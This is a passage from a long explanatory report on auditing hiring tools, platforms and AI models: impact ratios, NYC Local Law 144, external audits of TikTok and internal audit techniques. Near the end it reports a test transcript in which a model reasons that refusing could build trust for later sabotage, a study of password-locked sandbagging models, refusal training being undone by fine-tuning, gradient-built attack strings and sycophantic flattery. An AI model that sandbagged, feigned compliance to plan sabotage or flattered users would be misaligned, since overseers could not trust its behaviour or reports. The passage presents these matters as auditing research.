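Satisfying one of these interests leaves someone else worse off. If the employer keeps selecting 45 people from group A and wants an impact ratio of 0.8, it has to select 36 from group B, twelve more than before. Only four of group B's remaining applicants are qualified, so at least eight of the twelve will be unqualified. If it instead cut group A's selections to 30, it would turn away at least ten more qualified people from that group. Equalising the third metric by raising the cut-off for group B is worse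 for that group. If the higher cut-off left eight qualified people and one unqualified person, 89% of those selected would be qualified, as in group A, but a qualified applicant's chance of selection would fall from 80% to 40%. US law also forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes, so an American employer would have to change the tool or the job requirements.

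All of these figures depend on applicants having been correctly labelled as qualified or unqualified, which is a question of construct validity. Suppose the labels came from recruiters who recognised only 20 of the 40 qualified people in group B. The tool selects 16 of those 20, but only two of the 20 the recruiters overlooked, because it treats them as unqualified. A qualified person in group B then has a 45% chance of selection, compared with 80% in group A. An auditor who tested for equal error rates using the recruiters' labels would miss this gap, because by those labels the tool selects 80% of qualified people in both groups.

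The impact ratio needs no such labels, which is a strong practical advantage. Anyone who knows how many people from each group applied and how many got through can calculate it. But it cannot show whether a gap comes from the tool, the applicants' qualifications or something earlier.

### The four-fifths rule

The 0.8 mark comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies issued in 1978. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, regulators may suspect disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, stress that this is a convention, not a law. Whether a ratio falls just below or just above 0.8 does not show whether discrimination occurred, but employers and software makers have good reason to aim for the mark because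 meeting it reduces scrutiny.

The four-fifths rule has lost official support this year. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on the law, concluded in a 9 June opinion that the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the rule, rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal ban on job discrimination. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race to even out results. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then sent the White House a proposal to withdraw them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the commission voted 2–1 on 8 December to rescind the selection standards, including the four-fifths rule.

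Employers lost an official number with the vote, but they still face most of the legal risk from unequal results that made it useful. *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), an analysis by the employment law firm Constangy, points out that liability for disparate impact remains without the guidelines. The National Law Review adds that, by the EEOC's own account, other federal agencies may continue to apply them.

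### New York City's metric without a pass mark

Local Law 144 requires employers to have a tool independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants at least ten business days before using it. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

The department's rules prescribe how the auditor calculates impact ratios. If a tool selects people, the auditor calculates the ratios from selection rates. If it scores them, the auditor takes the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample and divides it by the highest such share. The auditor does this for each sex, for each ethnic group and for combinations of the two. In the City of New York's example, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women and 0.47 for white men.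 The rules do not stop an employer from using the tool once the employer has published these figures.

The example also shows how unstable the ratio is in small groups, since it includes only 12 Asian women. In another of the city's examples, a tool selects seven of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data if they explain why and publish the underlying numbers. This is statistically reasonable, but it means the audit protects the smallest minorities least.

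The scoring metric is a poor fit for the ranking tool. If 200 men and 200 women apply and 100 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00, which indicates perfect parity. But the recruiter reads only the top twenty, who could be 18 men and two women. An auditor who counted only those twenty as selected would get a ratio of 0.11. The law also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so a penalty for career gaps would show up only to the extent that it lowered women's overall results.

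Auditors have to settle much else themselves. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules do not specify how auditors get access to the algorithm, what further evidence they collect or how they interpret it. It adds that auditors may exclude some historical data, such as certain periods, if the exclusion is public. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino built software for these audits at the auditing firm Eticas. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), they list the impact ratios and the reliability of the data among the problems they met.

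Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if they rely on its output alone, give that output more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters open only the twenty applications the tool scores highest is surely covered. Another could combine the same score with years of experience, weight the two equally, and conclude that it needs no audit.

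### What happened after the law took effect

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the audits. The students searched as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, and the researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and 11 employers had published both. The sample consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may not hold for warehouses or shops.

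The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some used no such tool, and others had decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no report therefore cannot tell whether the employer has violated the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The number of reports had hardly grown a year later. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) put it at 25, two of which the companies had since taken down.

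The published results look suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers hid bad results, but that is the most likely explanation. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, while the city fine for publishing nothing is at most $1,500 a day and is a risk only if somebody notices.

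In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of New York City's first two years of enforcing Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025. The law covers AI hiring tools, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces it. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials at three city agencies, made test calls to the city's 311 hotline and re-examined 32 companies whose published audits the department had already checked, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department had found one problem among the 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the test calls never reached the department.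 In one case, Timko and Schmidt report, the hotline told the caller to complain to the employer.

The 17 are potential violations, and the department declined to investigate all of them fully, so nobody has established how many were real. All 32 companies had published an audit, which makes them the most compliant part of the market. The review therefore shows that the department did a poor job of checking employers that published audits, but it doesn't estimate how many employers published none. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it was unlikely to see any because its complaint line misdirected most callers. It accepted ten of 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints.

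Enforcement may become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, reports that the department has a new commissioner, a larger budget and a research division. It advises companies to list their hiring tools.

### Was publication enough?

Defenders of Local Law 144 can reply that it was meant only to make the numbers public, not to fail anyone. Discrimination in hiring was already illegal, and the law expressly preserves applicants' right to sue and the powers of the city's human rights commission. Any single pass mark would also have been arbitrary, as the example of groups A and B illustrates. On this view, publishing the numbers would let applicants avoid biased tools, lead employers to demand better ones, and show regulators and lawyers where to look for discrimination.

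This argument is respectable, but it depends on employers publishing their reports, and few did. Applicants must also be able to find the reports, yet trained students often failed to do so within half an hour, after clicking through 19 pages on average. Applicants must then understand the reports, but none of the 13 distinct ones that Wright and colleagues read contained enough explanation to guide a job seeker. Finally, applicants need another option. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one, and nobody publishes impact ratios for human recruiters.

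Regulators have not made up for this. The EEOC could have used the reports to find cases of disparate impact, but it is now withdrawing from that work. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) reports that the agency has also voted to stop collecting yearly data on the race and sex of large companies' workers. Local Law 144 takes its categories from the form used to collect that data, so the city may have to define its own.

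The law has had some effects that do not show up in a count of reports. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, and Wright and colleagues think that having to measure results makes companies reconsider what they buy. But employers would get these benefits from an unpublished audit too, so on the evidence so far they do not support the case for publication alone.

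Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum impact ratio, even an arbitrary one. By itself, this could make matters worse, because an employer with a ratio of 0.6 would have even more reason to decide that the law does not cover its tool. Lawmakers should first adopt their other proposals, which are to define coverage by what a tool does, regardless of how much weight the employer claims to give it, and to collect all reports in one public place. Cunningham and Witt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that Connecticut employers must tell applicants about such tools from October 2027 but do not need a bias audit. Courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, which gives employers a reason to test but no reason to disclose bad results.

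## Testing a system from outside

Outsiders can test a system even when the company that runs it keeps its own test results private. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) sets out how to do this for online platforms. Its cautionary example is SABRE, the flight-booking system that American Airlines provided to travel agents. Agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so the airline ranked its own flights first. The airline's president told the US Congress that it had built the system in order to favor its own flights.

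Only one of the five designs, reading the code, requires the company to hand something over. The other four use what any outsider or user can see. Those four and the older method of paired applications are still the main ways of testing a system without the company's help.

| Design | Input | Control | What the auditor measures | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired queries | Two inputs that differ in one characteristic | The other half of the pair | Difference in score or decision | Invented inputs that differ from real ones |
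| Scraping | Automated requests for public pages or data | Usually none | What the platform shows publicly | Missing or biased data, changes to the pages |
| Automated accounts | Scripted behaviour of invented users | Accounts with the same history that behave differently | What each account is shown | Personalisation noise, unrealistic behaviour |
| Donated data | Real users' histories | None, unless the auditor assigns tasks | What people actually saw | Unrepresentative volunteers |
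| Surveys | Questions to users | Other groups of respondents | What people report | Poor memory, pressure to give acceptable answers |

The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess risks such as harm to mental well-being, which is too vague for any of these designs to test. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, suggest turning such a risk into a scenario that specifies the people affected, the harm, the part of the platform involved and the wider effect. In their example, a social media feed shows a young adult in a personal crisis too much content about self-harm. An auditor can count how much of this content an account receives.

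### Paired queries

The journalist investigating the ranking tool sends in pairs of applications that are identical except that one shows a career gap. She repeats this for different jobs and levels of experience, then calculates the average difference in score. If she can see only the employer's replies, she has to compare how often each version gets an interview, and she cannot separate the tool's effect from the recruiter's.

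The main weakness is that invented pairs can differ from real applicants. Women who return from leave may also have older references or ask for part-time work, and the tool might penalise those things rather than the leave. A cue can also have more than one meaning. For example, a surname chosen to suggest ethnicity may also suggest social class.

Sandvig and colleagues concede that such tests waste the time of people who never agreed to take part, and they accept this only when the question is important. They contrast discrimination research with a Columbia University professor's study of customer service, in which he sent restaurants letters falsely claiming that he had got food poisoning. The owners of two dozen restaurants sued. Fake applications could do more direct harm, because each one that reaches the top twenty displaces a real applicant. The journalist should therefore use a trial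 version of the tool or a vacancy set up for the test.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Auditors can also test a system on inputs for which they know the right answers. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru, tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Buolamwini and Gebru first labelled each face by gender and skin type. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

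Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the original study had not named, Amazon and Kairos, and found error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

Amazon and Kairos did worse, which suggests that being named led the other companies to improve. But nobody had tested those two on these photographs before, so they may have improved too. A public test set also becomes less informative over time, since companies can train on similar pictures.

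### How many tests are enough

Differences between groups can arise by chance, so an auditor has to decide in advance how many cases to collect. This depends on the size of the gap and on two error rates. At a significance level of 5%, the auditor accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. With 80% power, the auditor has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the chosen size if it exists. For selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of cases needed in each group is approximately

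*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

An auditor needs about 77 applicants per group to detect the gap in the earlier example, in which the tool selected 45% of group A and 24% of group B. If the tool selected 36% of group B, exactly four-fifths of group A's rate, the auditor would need about 463 per group. A journalist who sends 50 applications from each group and finds no significant difference has therefore ruled out only a very large gap. Matched pairs usually require fewer cases because they remove differences between applicants that are unrelated to the characteristic being tested.

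A system can also pass every test and still fail in use. If it fails 1% of the time, the chance that it passes 300 random tests in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An auditor who has seen no failures in 300 tests can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. Even at one failure in 10,000, a chatbot that answers a million questions a day could still give a hundred bad answers in that time.

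Open-ended language models make sampling harder still. The 1% figure holds only if the auditor draws test questions at random from the questions people actually ask, and an outsider has no list of them. A model can also answer the same question differently each time, so the auditor may ask each one several times. But if the question largely determines whether the model fails, asking 30 questions ten times each is in effect 30 tests rather than 300, and the failure rate could be almost 10% even if the model passed every time.

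Some failures appear only late in a long conversation, and the number of possible conversations is practically unlimited. Someone must also judge each answer, which is harder for a page of advice than for a yes or no. People who want a model to misbehave choose their questions deliberately rather than at random, so to find out what they could achieve, an auditor has to search for the questions that produce the worst answers. If the search fails, the auditor cannot calculate whether the model is safe or the search missed something.

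### Scraping and published data

A scraper is a program that requests public pages, or queries a platform's data interface, and saves the results. A journalist at The Atlantic used one to count 76,897 film categories on Netflix. Scraping is inexpensive, but it usually involves no experiment, so it shows what a platform displays but not why.

The saved pages may also be a poor sample. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes random samples, in which every post has the same chance of inclusion, from convenience samples of whatever is easiest to collect. Researchers who search for particular hashtags miss posts on the same subject that don't use them. They also miss anything that moderators have already removed, which is a serious gap if they want to know how well moderation works. A platform's data interface may return a biased selection without researchers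 noticing. The platform can also cut off access, as X did when it ended free access to its interface in 2023.

Scrapers also face legal risks. One of Sandvig's co-authors received advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal under US computer crime law. In 2020, in a case Sandvig and other researchers had brought, a federal court held that breaking a website's terms of use is not in itself a crime under that law. Platforms can still block or sue scrapers.

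Outsiders can sometimes find problems without collecting new data, by checking a platform's published figures against each other. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, did this with Instagram's reports under the Digital Services Act. The first report gave a total of 76.3 million content removals, but its listed categories added up to only 4.9 million. The total included unspecified "other violations". Much of the gap may be spam, which the first report did not list separately and which accounted for 29.6 million removals in the second. By the fourth report the gap had shrunk to about 148,000. A regulator could ask Instagram to explain such a discrepancy, though it does not prove that Instagram misreported anything.

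### Automated accounts

An auditor has to see a platform that personalises what it shows as a particular user would. Sandvig and colleagues proposed doing this with "sock puppets", programs that pose as users. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used a recent version of this method to find out how much control people have over TikTok's main feed.

In one audit, researchers ran the TikTok app on simulated phones. An account searched for a topic, such as cooking, and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those about cooking and skipping the rest. A control account skipped everything. Cooking videos made up 44.5% of the first account's feed and 8.5% of the control's.

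The researchers then copied the trained account. They recorded the signals the app had sent to TikTok about each video and replayed them from new accounts, which gave those accounts the same viewing history. When they tested this method, four copies received about as much cooking content as the original and far more than untrained accounts. A copy is a better control than an untrained account because the copies start from the same point and the researchers can change one behaviour at a time.

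In one experiment, two copies of an account kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them, and two marked them "Not Interested". Each pair received 400 videos. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of these for the pair that kept watching, 16% for the pair that skipped and 4.75% for the pair that chose "Not Interested". All three differences between pairs were significant at the 99% level.

That calculation treats the 400 videos as independent, although each recommendation depends on earlier ones and each figure came from only two accounts. Repeated runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting are more convincing. In ten of the 15 runs, the button reduced unwanted videos more than skipping did, and the other five showed no clear difference. Kaplan and colleagues also used a language model to sort the videos by topic from their descriptions, and it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos. This should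 affect all the accounts similarly, so the comparison holds, but the true share of cooking videos was probably higher.

Other audits have struggled with personalisation noise, meaning differences between feeds that are unrelated to the behaviour under test. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) ran two accounts that behaved identically and found that the hashtags in their feeds were only 10% alike on average. *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022), one of the studies it tried to repeat, had found 35%. An auditor who compares one test account with one control will therefore almost always find a difference, and needs several identical accounts to learn how much of it is noise.

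The earlier study found that following a creator influenced the feed most, whereas Mosnar and colleagues found that watching videos had more influence than following or liking. TikTok may have changed its algorithm, but they discovered another possible reason when they requested the accounts' records under EU data protection law. For most accounts, the likes and follows were missing, apparently because TikTok did not register those made on its website, so the algorithm may never have received them.

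The researchers also reported that they had to keep rewriting their software because the code of TikTok's website changed several times during the two months of testing and differed between countries. TikTok banned five accounts during the audit and 15 more afterwards, and it banned accounts in Italy so fast that they could not test there at all. Repeating the earlier work took about nine person-months. A regulator who wants to know whether a platform has fixed a problem needs repeatable tests, and these experiences suggest that each repetition will take considerable work.

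Automated accounts are also less varied than people. In *ClipMind*, Gong, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) used AI models to analyse the videos TikTok recommended to such accounts. They found no evidence that an interest in war or mental health led to ever more extreme content. This is evidence against a common fear, but a real teenager who watches at night and shares videos with friends might get a different feed.

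### Explanations that could not be true

One TikTok audit largely avoided the problem of noise. For a time, TikTok gave users reasons for its recommendations, such as "This video is popular in your country". Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, used automated accounts to collect these reasons and compared them with what the accounts had done. One account had never posted a comment, yet TikTok explained 34% of the videos recommended to it by saying "You commented on similar videos".

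The auditors did not need a control group, because they knew everything the account had done. A single false explanation would have shown that the feature was unreliable, and the 34% shows that the error was common, at least for that account. The result shows why an auditor should not accept a platform's explanations as evidence of how its algorithm works, although it does not reveal why TikTok recommended the videos. Nobody can repeat the test in its original form, because the feature has disappeared.

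### A proposed test of advertising to minors

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) found little technical testing in the platforms' official audit reports. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, they propose using automated accounts to check whether platforms obey the ban on profiling minors for advertising, but they have not yet run the test.

The auditor would create two sets of accounts that differ only in age, 14 to 17 in one and 18 to 25 in the other. Each account gets an interest, such as beauty, gaming or fitness, and both sets contain the same mix of interests, genders and EU countries. The accounts first search for and watch videos about their interest. They then use the platform for up to an hour a day over, for example, 20 days, while the auditor counts the advertisements that match the interest. If the minors' accounts do not receive significantly fewer matching advertisements than the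 adults' accounts, Solarova and colleagues would conclude that the platform is profiling minors.

The design is practical and would produce evidence that an auditor cannot get from a policy document, but the decision rule is flawed. A platform fails if the test finds no significant difference between minors and adults, but the sample may only have been too small to show one. Suppose that 36% of advertisements match an account's interest by chance, and that profiling raises the share to 45% for adults. With 100 advertisements per group, an auditor would miss this difference about three times in four, and a platform that obeyed the law would fail. A platform could also profile minors half as much as adults and pass, although the law does not allow any profiling of known minors for advertising.

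A third set of accounts, for minors with no viewing history, would show how many advertisements match by chance. A clearly higher number of matches among minors with an established interest would suggest profiling. The auditor would still have to rule out advertisements that match the video beside them rather than the user. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that current audits of this type are technically demanding and often simulate users unrealistically.

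### Donated data and surveys

Real users can provide data that automated accounts cannot. Under EU data protection law, people can ask a platform for a copy of their data and pass it on to researchers. A browser extension can also record what they see. The auditor removes personal details, classifies the content and compares what different groups received.

The volunteers are rarely typical, and the auditor cannot assign people to groups at random. If poorer users see more gambling advertisements, the platform may be targeting them, or those users may have searched for betting sites more often. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) therefore combined real users' histories with automated accounts, which can isolate the effect of a single action. According to Mosnar and colleagues, the study found that personal interests and actions explained only 30–50% of the videos in a feed. The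 study cautions that its sample of real users was not necessarily representative.

Sandvig and colleagues preferred an intermediate design, in which the auditor pays many people to do set tasks, such as typing the same search from different countries, and send in the results. The auditor regains some control, and platforms have less reason to object to real people than to programs. This design costs more, and people who do such tasks may not resemble other users either.

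Surveys can measure effects that don't appear on a screen, such as whether a feed makes people anxious or a recruiter trusts a score too much. The auditor chooses a sample, asks every group the same questions and compares the answers. Surveys are a poor way to find out what an algorithm did, because people forget and tend to give answers that make them look good. Sandvig and colleagues cite error rates of up to 50% when researchers compared what people reported with what they had done. A survey of rejected applicants would be an even worse test of the ranking tool, because applicants such as the woman ranked 21st don't know their scores.

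### Researchers' right to platform data

Many of these difficulties arise because platforms control the data. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, urged policymakers to support academics and civil-society groups, who had pioneered these methods and routinely met obstacles in using them. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act supports their research on very large platforms and search engines in two ways.

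Researchers who study systemic risks in the EU can ask a platform for data that is publicly accessible, such as posts and view counts. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data secure, but they do not have to work at a university. The platform must provide access without undue delay.

To get data that is not public, such as records of what the algorithm recommended, researchers must belong to a research organisation and apply for "vetted" status. The national regulator in the country where the platform is established, often Ireland, checks the application and sends the platform a request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. Vetted researchers must publish their results free of charge.

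This second route needed detailed rules, which the Commission adopted in July 2025 as a delegated act, a regulation that supplements a law. The act, which took effect on 29 October 2025, created a shared online portal for applications. It also requires platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold and provides for mediation when a platform disputes a request. Such data could answer questions that outside tests cannot, such as how many real 15-year-olds saw a type of advertisement. Outside tests remain useful for checking the data, since the platform still extracts it.

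The case against X shows how long access can take even when the data is public. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first decision that a platform had breached the Digital Services Act. One of the three breaches concerned researchers' access to data, and the others concerned the paid blue checkmark and the archive of advertisements. X's terms of service barred researchers from collecting public information independently, for example by scraping (Pingen 2025, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* reports that X's own procedure for granting access was full of obstacles, which hindered research into several systemic risks.

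In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for improving transparency and researcher access and gave X six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). Researchers may have to wait until January 2027 for better access, more than three years after the Commission opened its investigation. X is also challenging the fine in court. The US government has backed the challenge, and the EU says it will defend its decision, ABC News reports in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

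Article 40 will soon matter for language models too, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, as Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act*. Article 40 does not help the journalist investigating the ranking tool, because the tool's maker is not a very large platform, so she will have to rely on her paired applications.

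## Examining a system and its maker from inside

Paired applications may show the journalist that the ranking tool marks people down for career gaps, but not why it does so or whether anyone at the software company knew. An auditor the company lets in can try to find out. Accountants have long gathered evidence inside organisations by reading records and questioning staff, and computer scientists have more recently developed ways to look inside a model. An audit of the ranking tool needs both approaches, because the model's parameters don't show whether recruiters open the applications it ranks low, and the staff may be unable to explain its scores.

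### Five ways to check one rule

The firms that first audited Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube under the Digital Services Act followed *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information. Solarova and colleagues list five techniques in the standard that come from financial auditing: inspection, observation, inquiry, confirmation and re-performance.

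Suppose the software company has responded to complaints with a new rule that the tool sends a rejection only after a recruiter has reviewed the application. An auditor can check this rule with each technique.

Inspection means examining documents, records, settings or samples of code. For example, if a person must review every rejection, the auditor reads the written rule, finds the setting that blocks unreviewed rejections, and checks whether 60 rejections drawn from the log each have a reviewer's name and a time. A missing name would show that someone got around the rule, but the auditor can't tell from a complete log whether the reviewers did more than click "reviewed".

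Observation means watching people carry out a procedure. For example, an auditor sits beside a recruiter and sees her open each application and read it for two minutes. But the recruiter knows the auditor is watching, and may work faster on other days.

Inquiry means asking people who know. Another recruiter, for example, mentions that on Friday afternoons he confirms a whole page of rejections at once. But staff may give the answer their employer would like, so the auditor compares what they say with the records.

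In confirmation, the auditor gets evidence directly from a third party. The employers that use the tool can state whether they have left the setting on, and the company that hosts the logs can supply its own copy. If one employer replies that it switched the setting off in March, the software company's written rule is weak evidence of how that employer uses the tool.

In re-performance, the auditor carries out the procedure independently. She submits a weak test application and tries to send the rejection without opening the application. She can also judge a sample of rejected applications herself, without seeing the recruiters' decisions. If she would have put forward one in ten, while the recruiters reversed none of the tool's last 2,000 rejections, their review is probably a formality.

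An audit evidence standard from Australia's standard-setter, AUASB (2006), also lists recalculation and analytical procedures, in which the auditor checks whether the figures make sense together. For example, if one recruiter reviewed 480 rejections in two hours, each took 15 seconds on average, and that calculation may be more useful to the auditor than several interviews.

These techniques were made for checking human routines, such as reviewing rejections. Solarova and colleagues object that the techniques capture a single moment. A control in a ledger or an approval workflow keeps working unless someone changes it, but a platform's algorithm constantly reacts to its users. The techniques also test only whether a control operates as documented, so a recruiter who carefully reads every application but shares the tool's bias would pass.

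All of this depends on records. According to Verma and colleagues, AI developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional, and many lack effective logs. If the tool stores the rejection but not who opened the application, the auditor has nothing to sample or calculate from.

### What each kind of access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes what an auditor can do with black-box, grey-box and white-box access to a model, and with "outside-the-box" access to information about how the company built and uses the system.

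| Access | What the auditor gets | A question it opens up |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Does the score fall when an application shows a career gap? |
| Grey-box (partial) | Some internal values, such as the probability of each possible output | How close was the model to a different output? |
| White-box | All parameters and internal computations | Which input would make the model fail worst, and does it register career gaps at all? |
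| Fine-tuning | The right to train a copy further | Does the model have abilities that it does not normally show? |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, logs, documents, staff | Where did the fault come from, and who knew about it? |

Outside-the-box access is separate from the black-, grey- and white-box levels, since an auditor can have every document and no way to run the model. The labels also vary between papers. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor was able to do. It should also state how long the auditor had access, because full access for three days may be less useful than partial access for a month. Charnock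 and colleagues treat time as a separate dimension of access.

Black-box access is more useful when it includes the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer, which auditors cannot always read. In a test transcript that Anthropic published in 2026, a model set up to sabotage the company refused to carry out an unauthorised deployment, but its reasoning included the idea that refusing might build trust and bring more autonomy "later for actual sabotage". An auditor who saw only the answer would have recorded a pass, though few models' written reasoning will reveal their motives this clearly.

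Grey-box access makes rare outputs easier to study. If a language model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an auditor who can only query the model may need tens of thousands of attempts to see it. An auditor who can read the probability of each successive word can multiply these probabilities to get the probability of that exact answer in a single pass, but must have thought of the wording first.

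With white-box access, the auditor can compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. A program can use them to find the inputs that do the most damage, such as a meaningless string of characters that lifts any CV into the top twenty and that a person would be unlikely to guess. Outsiders can sometimes use this method too, by developing attacks on open models and then trying them on closed ones. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way.

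White-box access also lets an auditor look for evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by echoing their politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal values whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be adjusting its answers to that claim. The same test would work for career gaps in the ranking tool. A classifier's failure to detect the gaps would be stronger evidence than a few hundred clean answers, but the classifier may have been too weak to find them. If it did detect them, that would not prove that the model uses them.

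### Training a copy to see what it can do

Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model doesn't otherwise show. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning on a small number of new examples can undo much of that training. An auditor who is allowed to fine-tune a copy can find out what the model would do for someone who stole it, or for a customer who is also allowed to fine-tune it.

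Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors can catch a model that deliberately underperforms in tests. The researchers, mostly from Britain's AI Security Institute, split into two teams. One trained five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. The second team spent 160 hours auditing the models, using transcripts, prompts and a form of lie detector that reads numerical values inside the model. The auditors classified one of the five models correctly, missing one underperformer and wrongly accusing all three honest models.

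The auditors then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single worked example of a test question restored the full performance of both underperformers. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models before a test to remove any hidden underperformance, whether or not they can detect it. They caution that models locked with a password may be easier to restore to full performance than a model that underperforms strategically. The experiment had only five models and one team of auditors, so it cannot yield a reliable success rate, but it does show that decoys can easily mislead auditors.

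### Information about the company

Auditors can use training data to find where a fault began. Auditors of widely used datasets have found hateful and child-abuse material that the datasets' creators had overlooked. If auditors know which tests the company has run, they can avoid repeating them and see what hasn't been tested.

Brundage and colleagues list several dozen sources of this kind, from system logs and records of computing power to board minutes, approval emails, complaints and casual conversations with employees. The list combines computer scientists' techniques with accountants' techniques, such as interviews and "walkthroughs", in which the auditor follows a process from start to finish. Suppose the auditor of the ranking tool has measured the penalty for career gaps and traced it to old recruiting decisions. A ticket showing that an engineer reported the penalty last spring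 and that a manager closed the report would make the problem a failure of management and not only a technical fault.

### When deeper access is worth having

The case for black-box audits is stronger than the title of Casper and colleagues' paper suggests. Another paper, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treats black-box access as the minimum an audit needs. It also credits such access with working for any kind of model, carrying fewer risks for the company and producing results that match how the system behaves in practice.

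Sarah Cen, who co-wrote that paper, has since helped to measure what auditors gain from more access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of a model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and the auditor's size, which represents computing power.

In one task, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. A larger auditor reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor was large enough to use them. Seeing the model's internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, as expected, since the gap is a property of the outputs. For anyone auditing the ranking tool for unequal scores, a few thousand extra test applications would probably help more than the source code.

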